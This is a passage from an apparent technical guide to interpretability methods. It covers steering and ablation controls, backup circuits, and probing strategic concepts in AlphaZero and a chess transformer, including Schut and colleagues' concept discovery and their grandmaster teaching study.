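A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative one pushes away from it. Chess researchers have amplified concepts in AlphaZero similarly. Besides subtracting her direction in front of the dummy, the owner could add it while the robot drives along an empty aisle and see whether the robot stops even though nobody is there.

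Removal takes out whatever the activations contain along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This sets the reading along v to zero, but zero is not always neutral. Suppose the reading averages 12 when the robot gives way and 8 when it doesn't. The neutral value is then 10, halfway between the two. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such changes on one scale, called λ, where 1 is the original value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite case. In this example

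reading = 10 + 2λ

so setting the reading to zero corresponds to λ = −5. The owner would think she had removed "giving way" when she had in fact pushed the activations far beyond "not giving way". She should set the reading to 10 or 8 instead.

For a concept that comes in degrees, the owner can also test whether the behaviour changes by the right amount. *Pretty Linear Liars* calls a probe intervention-faithful if shifting the concept's represented value changes the output by the same amount as a real change in the concept would. If the owner has a direction for the distance to the nearest worker, she can shift the represented distance by one metre and record the robot's speed, then move the dummy by one metre and compare the speeds. This is easy for her because she stages her own scenes, but few researchers who work with found data can check it so directly.

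### Random directions as a control

Any large enough push can change what a network does, so a test of a learned direction needs a random direction to show how much of the change comes from the push itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a language model along a random direction lowered the share of outputs in a category called "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The learned direction had a much larger effect. At the higher strength, adding it gave a share 34 points above the share for the random direction, and subtracting it gave a share 25 points below.

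The basic control is therefore a random direction of the same length, or preferably many such directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared learned and control directions at 109 settings across four language models and seven behaviours, such as refusing requests. On held-out questions, the learned directions moved the probability of the target answer an average of 12 percentage points the intended way, while the average for the controls was close to zero.

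However, a random direction is a weak comparison. With 1,000 activations, its cosine similarity to the concept direction will usually be within about 0.03 of zero, so it mostly tests whether pushing along an irrelevant direction has the same effect. Pushes of equal length can also disturb a network by different amounts, because networks are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead adjusted each direction's strength until all of them changed a model's next-word probabilities by about the same amount on unrelated prompts. The warehouse owner could match directions by how much they change the robot's motor commands in empty aisles.

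Luo and colleagues tested a direction in Qwen3-14B meant to discourage the model from telling users what they want to hear. It had a larger effect than all 320 random directions and all 320 combinations of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. But four of the 320 directions computed from the same pairs of examples with randomly swapped labels had a larger effect, so the tested direction narrowly failed the strict standard they had set in advance.

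Those four were close copies of the original, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Swapping labels doesn't always destroy a direction. Suppose each of eight pairs differs by exactly v, and a random swap reverses three of them. The average difference is then (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25 times v, which becomes v again when rescaled to full length. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the control directions are to the one under test.

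Shuffled directions point backwards as often as forwards, so in Raj's comparison their effects could have averaged out to zero even if some of them were large. The spread of these effects is therefore more informative than their mean. Reversing the learned direction is another simple check. When Luo and colleagues did this, the effect went from 4.2 to −3.9 on their scale, as expected if the direction controls the behaviour and doesn't merely disrupt the model.

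### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can put the network into a state that no real input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two activations, and all normal points lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that three common types of intervention, including one based on differences of means, produced activations outside the normal range.

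This is often harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the network never uses in normal operation. If that pathway produces the expected behaviour, the test succeeds even though the network doesn't normally produce the behaviour that way.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four language models. The pathways did nothing on any normal test prompt, but many interventions activated them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between the changed activations and normal ones did not help identify these misleading interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

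Checking neurons further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited every later neuron to its normal range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

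Such pathways seem to be rare in unmodified models, at least in the form this test can detect. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setup, where the researchers trained a direction to change the answer while excluding the directions that normally carry the information. A direction computed from staged examples should be less likely to use such pathways, because it isn't trained to make the intervention succeed.

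Some language models can report an intervention. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers told Gemma3-27B that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. For 242 of 500 concepts, it answered yes in at least 32% of trials, and it never answered yes when they injected nothing. Later layers evidently react to the disturbance as well as to the concept. The owner can reduce these problems by starting with small values of α and staying within the range of readings she sees in real scenes.

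### Side effects on other abilities

The owner's check that the robot still avoids trolleys and keeps to its lane may miss some of the damage that steering does to its driving. Raj chose steering strengths that should lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In 44 of 55 cases, the models stayed within that limit on new questions from the same tests. But on school mathematics problems, which he had not used to choose the strengths, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points. The mathematics test was small, and only 14 of 56 individual conditions showed a clear drop.

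Steering for one behaviour also changed others. Raj measured these side effects for all pairs of his seven behaviours and compared them with the cosine similarity between the behaviours' directions. The correlation was only 0.29, or 0.04 when he ignored signs and compared only sizes. Nearly perpendicular directions therefore don't rule out side effects, so the owner has to measure them.

Results can also depend on the test. Raj's directions had been reliable on questions with two possible answers, but some of them failed when the models wrote freely. A judge model rated how much invented information the responses contained, from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whether he steered towards invention or away from it. Because steering either way had the same effect, it most likely disrupted the models in general. For deception, too, a direction that works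 for reading may not work for steering.

### Backup routes

A network may behave normally after we remove a direction it uses, because another part can compensate. Researchers discovered such compensation in GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, normally supply the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing these heads had little effect on the model's preference for the right name, because backup heads contributed more. Removing them while holding the backup heads at their original outputs reduced that preference.

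Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backups don't need to notice that anything is missing. Some components push against the main one all the time, in proportion to its signal. When that signal disappears, so does the opposition. They write a component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ

and call it a counterweight if γ is negative. To see the consequence, suppose the direction for giving way adds 3λ to the braking score and a counterweight adds 1 − 2λ. (These numbers are invented.) In normal operation λ is 1, and the total is 3 − 1 = 2. When the owner sets the reading to its midpoint, λ is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 = 1. The score falls by only 1, although the direction was contributing 3.

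Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 components that the main signal could reach in four language models that judged statements true or false. The contributions of 68 components changed with the signal's strength in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion may differ elsewhere because they had picked components linked to words for truth and falsity. Their formula also held only within the normal range of activations.

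If the robot keeps giving way after the owner removes her direction, she can look for later components that now contribute more to braking. She can then repeat the removal while holding those components at their values from the unmodified run. If the robot now drives on towards the dummy but still stops for trolleys, the policy was using her direction. If it still gives way, the policy may not need the direction, or another component she hasn't found may be compensating for its removal.

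## Chess positions chosen to show a strategic idea

The warehouse owner had to film every scene herself and decide what counted as giving way. Chess players have already done much of this work. They have named strategic ideas, and teachers sort puzzles by idea to help students recognise each one in new positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that this is much like teaching from examples of a concept. One such idea is the knight outpost, a square deep in the opponent's half where enemy pawns cannot drive the knight away.

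Chess is also easy to experiment with. A researcher can delete a bishop from a position without changing anything else, then use a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions, to check which move is best. AlphaZero is particularly useful for this research because it learned only by playing against itself. If its network represents king safety, that concept did not come from human games or labels.

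### Concepts that a program can compute

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network without staging any positions. They defined a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. A simple example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the functions came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as mobility, threats and king safety. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 themselves.

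They applied these functions to positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept, they trained linear probes on 50,000 to 100,000 positions to predict the function's value from the activations of each of the network's 20 main layers. They repeated this with copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Many concepts were hard to predict from the network's input or from an untrained network, and the probes could not predict random labels from any layer. Accuracy began to rise quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Within the trained network, it usually rose over the first ten layers or so.

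These comparisons are important because a probe can read some concepts directly from the input board. Reading such a concept from layer 5 is therefore weak evidence of what the network has worked out.

A computed label is exact, but it may not measure quite what its name suggests. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer first version of the study, reports that a probe at layer 10 explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Among the positions with the largest errors were 12 where the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because the engine's search plays the exchange out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network apparently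 has to take the coming capture into account. The probe's worst errors therefore came partly from a difference between the two programs.

### Positions sorted by theme

The Strategic Test Suite relies on people's judgement instead of a formula. Swaminathan Natarajan and Dann Corbit created it around 2008 to help programmers test how well their engines handled strategy. The Lichess blogger jomega writes in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)* that the suite contains 1,500 positions, 100 for each of 15 themes. Engines helped check the positions. The four best moves in each position can earn up to 10 points, according to the website rebel13.nl.

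The solution to each position applies the theme, so the label describes the position and its best move together. For example, a position labelled "knight outposts" may have no knight on an outpost until the best move puts one there, while a position labelled "open files" may already contain an open file.

The short names of the themes can also mislead. *STS (v3.0)* (Swaminathan and Corbit, 2009) titles the knight set "Knight Outposts/Centralization/Repositioning", so some of its solutions may just bring a knight to a better square. *STS (v12.0)* (Swaminathan and Corbit, 2010) defines "center control" as placing a piece in the centre and excludes pawn moves, although pawns also control the centre. The suite has a separate theme for pawns, so a direction found by contrasting the two themes may partly represent "the best move is not a pawn move".

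### The sparsest vector that puts every pair in order

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, computed concept directions for AlphaZero in a different way from the classifiers and differences of means described earlier. Let z⁺ be a layer's activations for a position with the concept and z⁻ its activations for one without. They look for the vector v that solves

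minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|
such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every pair

The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising it tends to make most weights exactly zero, which gives a sparse vector. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

With 100 positions on each side, there are 10,000 pairs. All the inequalities hold if the lowest-scoring position with the concept scores at least as high as the highest-scoring position without it, which means a flat boundary separates the two sets. With 16,384 activations and only 200 positions, many vectors can separate them, so the method uses the L1 norm to choose among them.

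As printed, the problem also has a useless solution, because v = 0 satisfies every inequality. A working version needs a gap, such as v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ + 1. Suppose a layer has two activations, and in every pair the concept raises the first by 2 and the second by 1. The weights must then satisfy

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0.5, 0), with a norm of 0.5. The difference of means points along (2, 1). The smallest weights in that direction that satisfy the inequality are (0.4, 0.2), with a norm of 0.6. The sparse vector therefore gives the second activation zero weight, even though the concept affects it.

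A sparse vector is easy to inspect, but it can miss a concept that is spread over the board. Each of AlphaZero's main layers consists of 256 maps with one number per square. McGrath and colleagues imagine a map that is active on any square where a queen can be captured. A sparse probe might give weight only to the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest, even though the network contains the information for every square.

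The 2025 version of the study sets a looser requirement for single positions, that v·z ≥ 0 for each position that shows the concept. But AlphaZero's activations in the main layers are never negative, so any vector of positive weights would meet this requirement for every position, whether or not it shows the concept. Only the comparison positions make the vector specific to the concept.

### Results on held-out positions

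Schut and colleagues tested their vectors on a fifth of the examples, which they had set aside, by measuring how often the inequalities held. This measure is similar to AUROC, which also counts correctly ordered pairs. The results below are for layer 19, near the end of the network's main body.

| Examples | How a position gets its label | Score at layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, such as "bishop" | The piece is there, or a researcher has deleted it | 0.99 |
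| Strategic Test Suite | Experts chose the position for its theme | 0.92 |
| Stockfish concepts | Stockfish's formula puts it in the top 5% | 0.76 |

For each piece, Schut and colleagues took 100 positions from grandmaster games and made 100 more by removing the piece. Few comparison sets come this close to differing only in the concept. But removing a bishop also leaves one side with less material, so the direction could partly represent having more pieces. AlphaZero's input already includes each piece's location, so the 0.99 shows that the method can find information known to be there, but it isn't evidence that the network has computed anything interesting.

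More complicated concepts are harder to edit in this way because the rules of chess link them to one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so no edit can change only whether the queen can be captured.

The score of 0.92 for the test suite needs careful interpretation. To fit these vectors, Schut and colleagues compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in each puzzle with one that it rejected, rather than comparing outpost positions with other positions. They developed this method mainly to find new ideas to teach to grandmasters. A vector for "good for the player to move" might score the preferred sequence higher in many of these pairs without representing knight outposts at all. To check, one could test the outpost vector on puzzles about open files. If it also ordered those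 pairs correctly, it would probably represent good play in general. The scores for the 14 themes used also average about 0.99 at layer 19, and the paper doesn't explain why its summary gives 0.92.

The Stockfish score is probably lower partly because of the labels. A position just inside the top 5% counts as having the concept and one just outside counts as lacking it, although the two may be almost the same. Some labels may even be arbitrary. Three endgame concepts about queens and three about space have identical scores in all four layers tested: 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. This would happen if Stockfish's formula gave every position the same value for these concepts, so that the "top 5%" was whichever positions came first. White's mobility, by contrast, scored 1.0 in every layer. The average of 0.76 therefore mixes concepts the method could find with some it may have had no chance of finding.

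### How few positions are enough

Experts need time to produce labelled positions, so Schut and colleagues also tried smaller training sets, repeating each test with ten random samples. For pieces, as few as 10 examples often gave nearly the same held-out accuracy as the full set. For the test suite, 10 or 25 were enough.

Ten examples can be enough for pieces because the two sets are so well matched, and the whole difference between them may lie in a few activations. The result is weaker evidence of how many examples a vaguer idea would need. Scherbakov and colleagues found with their stories that a small set can be enough to sort new examples well without giving a stable direction, and Schut and colleagues measured only the sorting.

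They also noticed that piece concepts took more examples to find in the part of the network that estimates who is winning. They suggest that this part may represent bishops and knights together as "light pieces", since it has to reduce the whole position to a single number. A vector named "bishop" might then also respond to knights, and testing it on held-out pairs that differ only in a bishop would not reveal this.

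### Amplifying a concept

Schut and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's moves. They replaced a layer's activations z with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

where α is between 0 and 1. The fraction gives the concept vector the same length as the activations, and β then scales it. Unlike ordinary steering, this formula also shrinks the original activations. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.01, it halves the original activations and adds a push 1% as long as what remains.

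The researchers chose β = 0.01 after trying several values on two themes. In the part of the network that selects moves, the validation score was 59.4 at β = 0.01, changed little up to β = 0.1, and fell to 40.3 at β = 2. A large push evidently made the network play worse.

For each theme, the test used 100 puzzles with a list of accepted solutions. Schut and colleagues counted how often the network's first choice was on the list, without letting AlphaZero search ahead. Amplifying a theme's vector could raise this share, and the gain was larger for vectors with higher held-out scores. They graph the gains as a proportion of the original score and don't give exact figures.

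This is better evidence that the vectors matter than the held-out scores are, because the network's moves improved. The link between this improvement and the held-out scores is further evidence, because poor vectors should have helped as much as good ones if the improvement came only from shrinking the activations.

It is less clear that the network was applying the named idea. If the vector for knight outposts partly represents "the better line", amplifying it could help with any kind of puzzle. The puzzles also appear to include positions that Schut and colleagues used to fit the vectors. A stricter test would amplify each vector on new puzzles from all the themes, and do the same with random vectors of equal length. If the outpost vector helped only with outpost puzzles, its effect would be hard to explain as a general push towards good moves.

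### Shuffling the back rank

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) asked whether directions found in ordinary chess still work in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The rules are otherwise nearly the same and an outpost is just as useful, but memorised openings no longer help.

The model studied is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It reads the position as a line of text, followed by a candidate move. Its rating is about 2750 in standard chess, but it plays closer to an amateur's level in Chess960.

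The researchers took six themes from the Strategic Test Suite that make sense in both standard chess and Chess960. They built a Chess960 collection of 240 positions, 40 for each theme, from games between strong players. Experts rated above 2200 annotated the positions, and the researchers tried to match the difficulty of the original puzzles.

The main probe was a sparse concept vector adapted from Schut and colleagues. Instead of requiring every pair to be in the right order, it penalises pairs in the wrong order:

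loss = λ‖v‖₁ + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations for positions with and without the concept, taken at the move, which is the last item in the text. λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Lomasov and colleagues also used logistic regression on the same activations and a small neural network on the activations of the whole text. They tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18 and used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different fifth of the data each time.

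There were four combinations of training and test positions. The table gives the accuracy of the concept vector in each, in per cent.

| Theme | Standard only | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Both combined | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Advancing f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
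| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 82.2 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate for every theme when tested on Chess960. Average accuracy over the six themes dropped from 82% to 74% for the concept vector, from 77% to 69% for logistic regression and from 62% to 55% for the neural network. The 18 individual drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four reach 10, although Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%.

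### Has the network memorised patterns?

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. Its weak play in Chess960 supports this conclusion by showing that much of its skill depends on standard chess. But the drop in accuracy doesn't closely match what Chess960 changes. Pawns still start on their usual squares, yet accuracy for pawn play in the centre fell by 11 points, almost as much as for knight outposts.

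Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, though it makes the individual figures uncertain. If the 72.4% for knight outposts came from 40 outpost positions and 40 others, its standard error would be

√(0.724 × 0.276 / 80) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points. A drop of 11 points for one theme is then only about two standard errors. But all 18 comparisons fell, so the average drop is probably real, even though the three probes share the same test positions.

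The small collection matters more for the probes trained on Chess960 alone. Each had about 32 examples of its theme, compared with about 80 for standard chess, so lower accuracy is expected. Having fewer examples can't explain why probes trained on the full standard set also did worse on Chess960.

The two collections also differ in who made them. Natarajan and Corbit chose puzzles with a best move that engines could verify, while the Chess960 experts chose positions that clearly showed a concept. The experts may have used "knight outpost" more strictly than the puzzle set, which also covers centralisation and repositioning. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that changing the picture collection alone can change a concept's direction almost completely. Lomasov and colleagues could separate the effect of the collection from that of the shuffled back rank by having the same experts annotate 240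 new positions from standard games. If accuracy on those also fell to about 74%, the shuffled back rank would not be the cause.

Another possibility is that the network represents outposts in both games but the probe has learned where they usually occur in standard chess. In that case, it is the probe that depends on familiar patterns. The results for combined training offer a hint of this. Six themes with 100 standard and 40 Chess960 positions each make 840 positions. If adding Chess960 to the training data had made no difference, the concept vector's average accuracy on this mixture would have been

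(600 × 82.1 + 240 × 73.9) / 840 ≈ 80%

The actual average was 83%, and the other two probes also did better than this calculation predicts. So it appears that a single direction can work better across both games than the one fitted to standard chess. Some of the gain may have come from better accuracy on the standard positions, so separate results for the two games would be more informative.

The move in the input creates a different problem. The main probes read the activations at the move itself, and a move can reveal a lot about the theme. A move from c3 to d5 must be a knight's, and one from g2 to g4 is usually a pawn's. A probe could do well on "advancing f, g or h pawns" just by recognising such moves. The network also chose the move, while the label describes the idea an expert saw in the position. Since the network plays worse in Chess960, its move probably matches the expert's idea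 less often there. Accuracy would then fall even if the network represented the idea equally well in both games.

### Why accuracy falls in deeper layers

The concept vectors were about 80 to 85% accurate for well-defined themes in layers 2 to 5, but typically 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues take this to mean that the early layers represent chess ideas much as people do, while the late layers represent them very differently. They see a conflict between playing well and representing ideas as people do.

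McGrath and colleagues had found a similar decline for a few of AlphaZero's concepts. Probes detected threats and the difference in material more accurately in early layers than in later ones. The researchers suggest that the network may discard the information after using it, or may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Neither explanation requires the later layers to replace human ideas with alien ones. Once the network has used an outpost to evaluate a move, it may no longer need a separate record of the outpost.

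The neural network probe's results don't rule out the second explanation, even though it can detect some nonlinear patterns and still did worst. With suitable weights, it can use only the move and reproduce logistic regression exactly. It had access to at least as much information as logistic regression, yet its average accuracy on standard chess was 14 points lower. The shortfall must come from how it was trained or from having too few examples, so its failure in the later layers is only weak evidence that the information is gone.

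The probes may be accurate in the early layers because they rely on the type of move. Near the input, the activations at the move are likely to represent mostly the move itself, and later layers mix in more about the position and how good the move is. Probes that rely on the type of move would therefore have high accuracy in the early layers that declines in later ones, whether or not the network ever represents the strategic idea. Training the same probes on the text of the position and move, before the first layer, would show how much of the 80 to 85% accuracy comes from the input alone.

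## Concepts that unfold over several chess moves

In one position from AlphaZero's games, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that no other plan keeps White's advantage. A single position can't show this idea, because right after the queen retreats, White's attack just looks weaker.

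The researchers compared whole sequences of moves for the puzzles in the Strategic Test Suite, using an expert's theme as the label. To look for ideas that no expert has named, they dropped the label and took both the examples and the comparison set from AlphaZero's search.

### Preferred and rejected lines

AlphaZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search repeatedly follows these suggestions several moves deep and records how often it tried each move (the visit count) and how well the move turned out (the value estimate). This produces a preferred line of play, with the best move for each side in turn, and many other lines that the search rated lower.

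Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of a rejected one. The concept vector v is again the one with the smallest L1 norm, but the inequality now has to hold after every move:

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

In their 2023 version, Schut and colleagues use lines 5 or 10 moves deep. If an idea matters only to the player planning it, they apply the condition to every second position. They also add rejected lines that follow the preferred one for a move or two before branching off. These extra conditions rule out more of the vectors that would fit by chance.

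One starting position with lines ten moves deep gives only a few dozen inequalities, but a layer-19 vector has 16,384 weights, so many vectors satisfy the inequalities by accident.

The conditions can also exclude real plans, because they require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line after every move. A player who gives up space now to gain more later would break the condition for "space" at the start of the line.

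### Pursuing, preventing and near-ties

Schut and colleagues distinguish two reasons for preferring a line. It may increase something, such as the activity of the pieces, or it may avoid something, such as losing a piece. For the second case they reverse the inequality:

v·z⁺ₜ ≤ v·z⁻ₜ

But this is the same as (−v)·z⁺ₜ ≥ (−v)·z⁻ₜ, and v and −v have the same L1 norm, so both cases lead to the same vector with opposite signs. A person has to decide whether "keep the bishop" or "avoid losing the bishop" fits, because the mathematics is the same for both.

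A third possibility is that the two lines are about equally good and AlphaZero's choice between them is arbitrary. A vector fitted to such a pair would describe noise, so the researchers drop pairs with similar value estimates and visit counts. The 2023 version set the cut-offs at a gap of 0.20 in value and 10% in visits.

Dropping near-ties leaves only comparisons between lines whose value estimates are far apart, which makes the vector more likely to represent only "good for the player to move", as with the test suite's themes. Comparing two equally good lines that pursue different ideas would isolate a plan, but AlphaZero's preference is least informative for such pairs.

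### Vectors without names

Like other methods without labels, this one can find ideas that nobody thought to look for. It also avoids demonstrator bias, because AlphaZero's search isn't meant to demonstrate anything. But researchers can't test the resulting vector on new positions labelled by experts, as they could with a vector for "knight outpost", because experts can't label positions for an idea that has no name.

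The substitute is a set of prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector satisfies all the inequalities. Some prototypes will turn up by chance. If each of ten inequalities were a coin toss, a meaningless vector would satisfy all ten in about one position in 1,000, so a search of 100,000 positions would find about 100 prototypes. The real rate is probably higher, because neighbouring positions in a line are similar, so the inequalities tend to hold or fail together.

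Even good prototypes can be hard to interpret. In one, AlphaZero attacks with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where a grandmaster would have put it straight away. The pawn move exposes Black's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero can give up its queen for two lesser pieces. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. In another prototype of the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactical threats for long-term and preventive aims, but concede that the connection between the two positions may not be immediately clear.

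They also fitted a graph linking the new vector to the vectors for named concepts. The new vector had positive links to "space" and "recapture". These links give a rough idea of what it means, but the vectors for the named concepts have weaknesses of their own.

### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

To find vectors that represent something useful, the researchers tested whether another network could learn from their prototypes. The student was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero that played chess competently but rarely found the right moves in these positions. They used the latest copy whose first choice matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of those positions.

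They divided the prototypes at random into training and test positions. On the training positions, the student learned to match the finished network's move probabilities by minimising

Σ p_teacher(a) log(p_teacher(a) / p_student(a))

where the sum runs over all possible moves a. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The test score was how often the two networks then chose the same move in the test positions.

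Any student might improve by learning from a stronger player, so for comparison a second student learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In the examples Schut and colleagues show, students taught with prototypes improved much more on the concept's test positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

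The students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than those taught with random positions, so part of what they learned was useful in general. Prototypes may simply be better teaching examples, for example because more of them have one clearly best move. A stricter control would use random positions that match the prototypes in difficulty and in the size of the gap between the best line and the next.

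This step removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. The paper reports that figure as a result of the 20% rule for choosing the student, so it doesn't only reflect ideas that a student tried and failed to learn.

### Measuring novelty

Every strong player may already know a useful idea, so the researchers also looked for novelty, starting with their choice of positions. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61%. They kept positions where the two versions disagreed on the best move, so that the vectors would reflect something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

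They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those for the human games spanned 7,857. In layer 23, which helps select moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. Because of these differences, they focused their search for new concepts on these two layers.

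The novelty score measures how well each collection of games can reconstruct a vector. From each collection the researchers compute a set of basis directions u₁, …, u_k, and then find the combination closest to v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), and each collection supplies one direction, (1, 0) for human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's. The best human reconstruction is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is the human error minus AlphaZero's, or 0.28, and a positive score means AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better. A vector passes if its score is positive for every number of directions k that the researchers tried.

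This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teaching test. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teaching test and 175 would pass both filters.

The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. The vectors come from lines that AlphaZero preferred, so its games would probably reconstruct them slightly better than human games do, even if the vectors meant nothing. Computing vectors in the same way from positions in human games would show how large this advantage is. The score is also based on what grandmasters have played, and they may know ideas that they rarely get to use.

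### Four grandmasters

The last test was whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts, with no overlap between them. They first solved four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

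| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the 2025 version of the study by Schut and colleagues. The 2023 version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would fit 7 of 16. The counts in the table add up to 13 of 52 (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after.

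All four grandmasters improved, but the first accounted for nearly half of the total gain of 11 puzzles, and the fourth improved by only one. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The least varied set of changes that fits their counts is five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one, three unchanged and two down by one. Even these changes give a standard error of 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence that scores rose, though the researchers call the study only a proof of concept.

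### Learning an idea or learning a style

The study does not describe a control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier final puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to such priming.

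Such priming could raise scores substantially, because the puzzles all come from positions where AlphaZero's choice is unusual in similar ways. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A grandmaster who learned to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet one could do better on the puzzles for every concept without having learned any of the concepts.

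Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of understanding. One grandmaster in the 2023 version objected that a drawing move was "practically" wrong. AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people also consider which positions a tired opponent will find difficult. A player who rejects AlphaZero's move for such a reason gets no credit, even if they understand the idea behind it.

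When the researchers taught networks, they controlled for general improvement by training a second student on random positions. They could have used a similar control for the grandmasters, who each studied different concepts. Before and after the lessons, each grandmaster could also have solved puzzles for a concept taught only to another grandmaster. If scores rose equally on taught and untaught concepts, the grandmasters would have learned AlphaZero's style. A larger rise on taught concepts would be evidence that they had learned the concepts themselves.

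### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

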